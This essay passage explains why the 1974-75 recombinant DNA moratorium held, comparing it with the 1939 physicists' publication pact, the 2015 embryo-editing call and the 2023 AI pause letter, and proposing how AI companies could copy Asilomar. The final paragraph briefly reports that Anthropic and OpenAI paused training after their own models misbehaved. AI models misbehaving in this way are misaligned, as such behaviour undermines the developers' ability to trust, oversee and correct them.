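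The pause lasted about seven months, until an international conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says that scientists observed it universally. But a secret breach would have been hard to detect. The Soviet Union sent five scientists to Asilomar while it was building up a secret biological weapons programme, and the organisers had kept military uses off the agenda.

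About 140 people attended, including lawyers, officials and journalists. They agreed to resume most of the work under rules that became stricter as the risk of an experiment rose. The rules called for both physical containment, which meant safer laboratories and procedures, and biological containment, which meant using weakened *E. coli* that should die outside the laboratory. The participants kept a small class of experiments off limits because nobody knew how to do them safely.

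In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American research in the field, issued guidelines based on these recommendations and made compliance a condition of its funding. Companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, apparently more carefully than most universities did. The NIH relaxed the rules as evidence of safety accumulated, and by 2015 few of them still had much effect.

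The biologists' fears turned out to be almost groundless, so nobody knows how well the rules would have worked against a real danger. Grace doubts the rules' reliance on weakened bacteria, which were hardier than people thought. She also finds signs that the scientists' judgments favored their own interests. Several of them noticed that their colleagues thought other people's experiments were risky and their own were safe. Pollack said he would probably have explained away his concerns if the research had been his. It is not obvious that this group would have paused its research for years if the danger had been serious but uncertain.

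### Why the biologists' pause held

The biologists' request came from the leaders of their field, through a committee that the Academy had endorsed, whereas the proposal sent to Paris in 1939 came from two refugees. The biologists also asked for much less. They named particular experiments and planned a meeting to decide what came next, while the proposal to the French was open-ended and covered the most important discovery in their subject.

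The biologists stopped experiments, whereas the physicists tried to stop publication, and this difference also mattered. A physicist who broke the 1939 pact by publishing got the credit at once, but a biologist who broke the moratorium could get credit only by publishing the result, which would reveal the breach. In the earlier example of two laboratories, each would stay silent only if it was more than 50% sure that its rival would too. If disapproval halves the value of the credit for publishing, each needs to be only 20% sure.

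Unlike the nuclear physicists, the biologists did not have to fear that Hitler would get there first. An accident would have hurt their own staff first, and a lawyer's talk at Asilomar about legal liability frightened many of them. They also expected Congress to regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. NIH funding probably did more to secure compliance with the later guidelines than with the moratorium, which held before anyone could enforce it. The one success and one failure differ in so many ways that it is impossible to tell which difference decided the outcome.

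The method has not always worked in later attempts. In 2015, biologists called for a pause on editing the genes of human embryos. Three years later, a Chinese scientist announced the first babies born from edited embryos. Some other researchers had known what he was doing. A Chinese court sent him to prison. Vermeer thinks agreement was harder this time because the field was larger, more money was at stake, and people disagreed about ethics as well as safety. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* counts at least two cases in which scientists called for a moratorium and a meeting to settle the issues, a small number for such a well-known model.

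In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Vermeer notes that even many of its signatories ignored it. The proposed pause had a time limit, as the biologists' pause did, but the companies had not agreed on the danger and no respected body was ready to write rules when it ended.

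Some of this had changed by the autumn of 2026. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for a slower pace, and both companies had paused some training after their own models misbehaved. They could now copy the biologists by naming a few kinds of training run that all the leading companies would put off until a fixed date, with a meeting before then to write the rules. The terms would have to be clear enough for outsiders to notice a breach, because a company can profit from a model without publishing how it trained it. AI also lacks a funder like the NIH that nearly everyone depends on. The companies that rent out large data centres come closest, and they could make the rules a condition of their contracts, although several also build frontier models.
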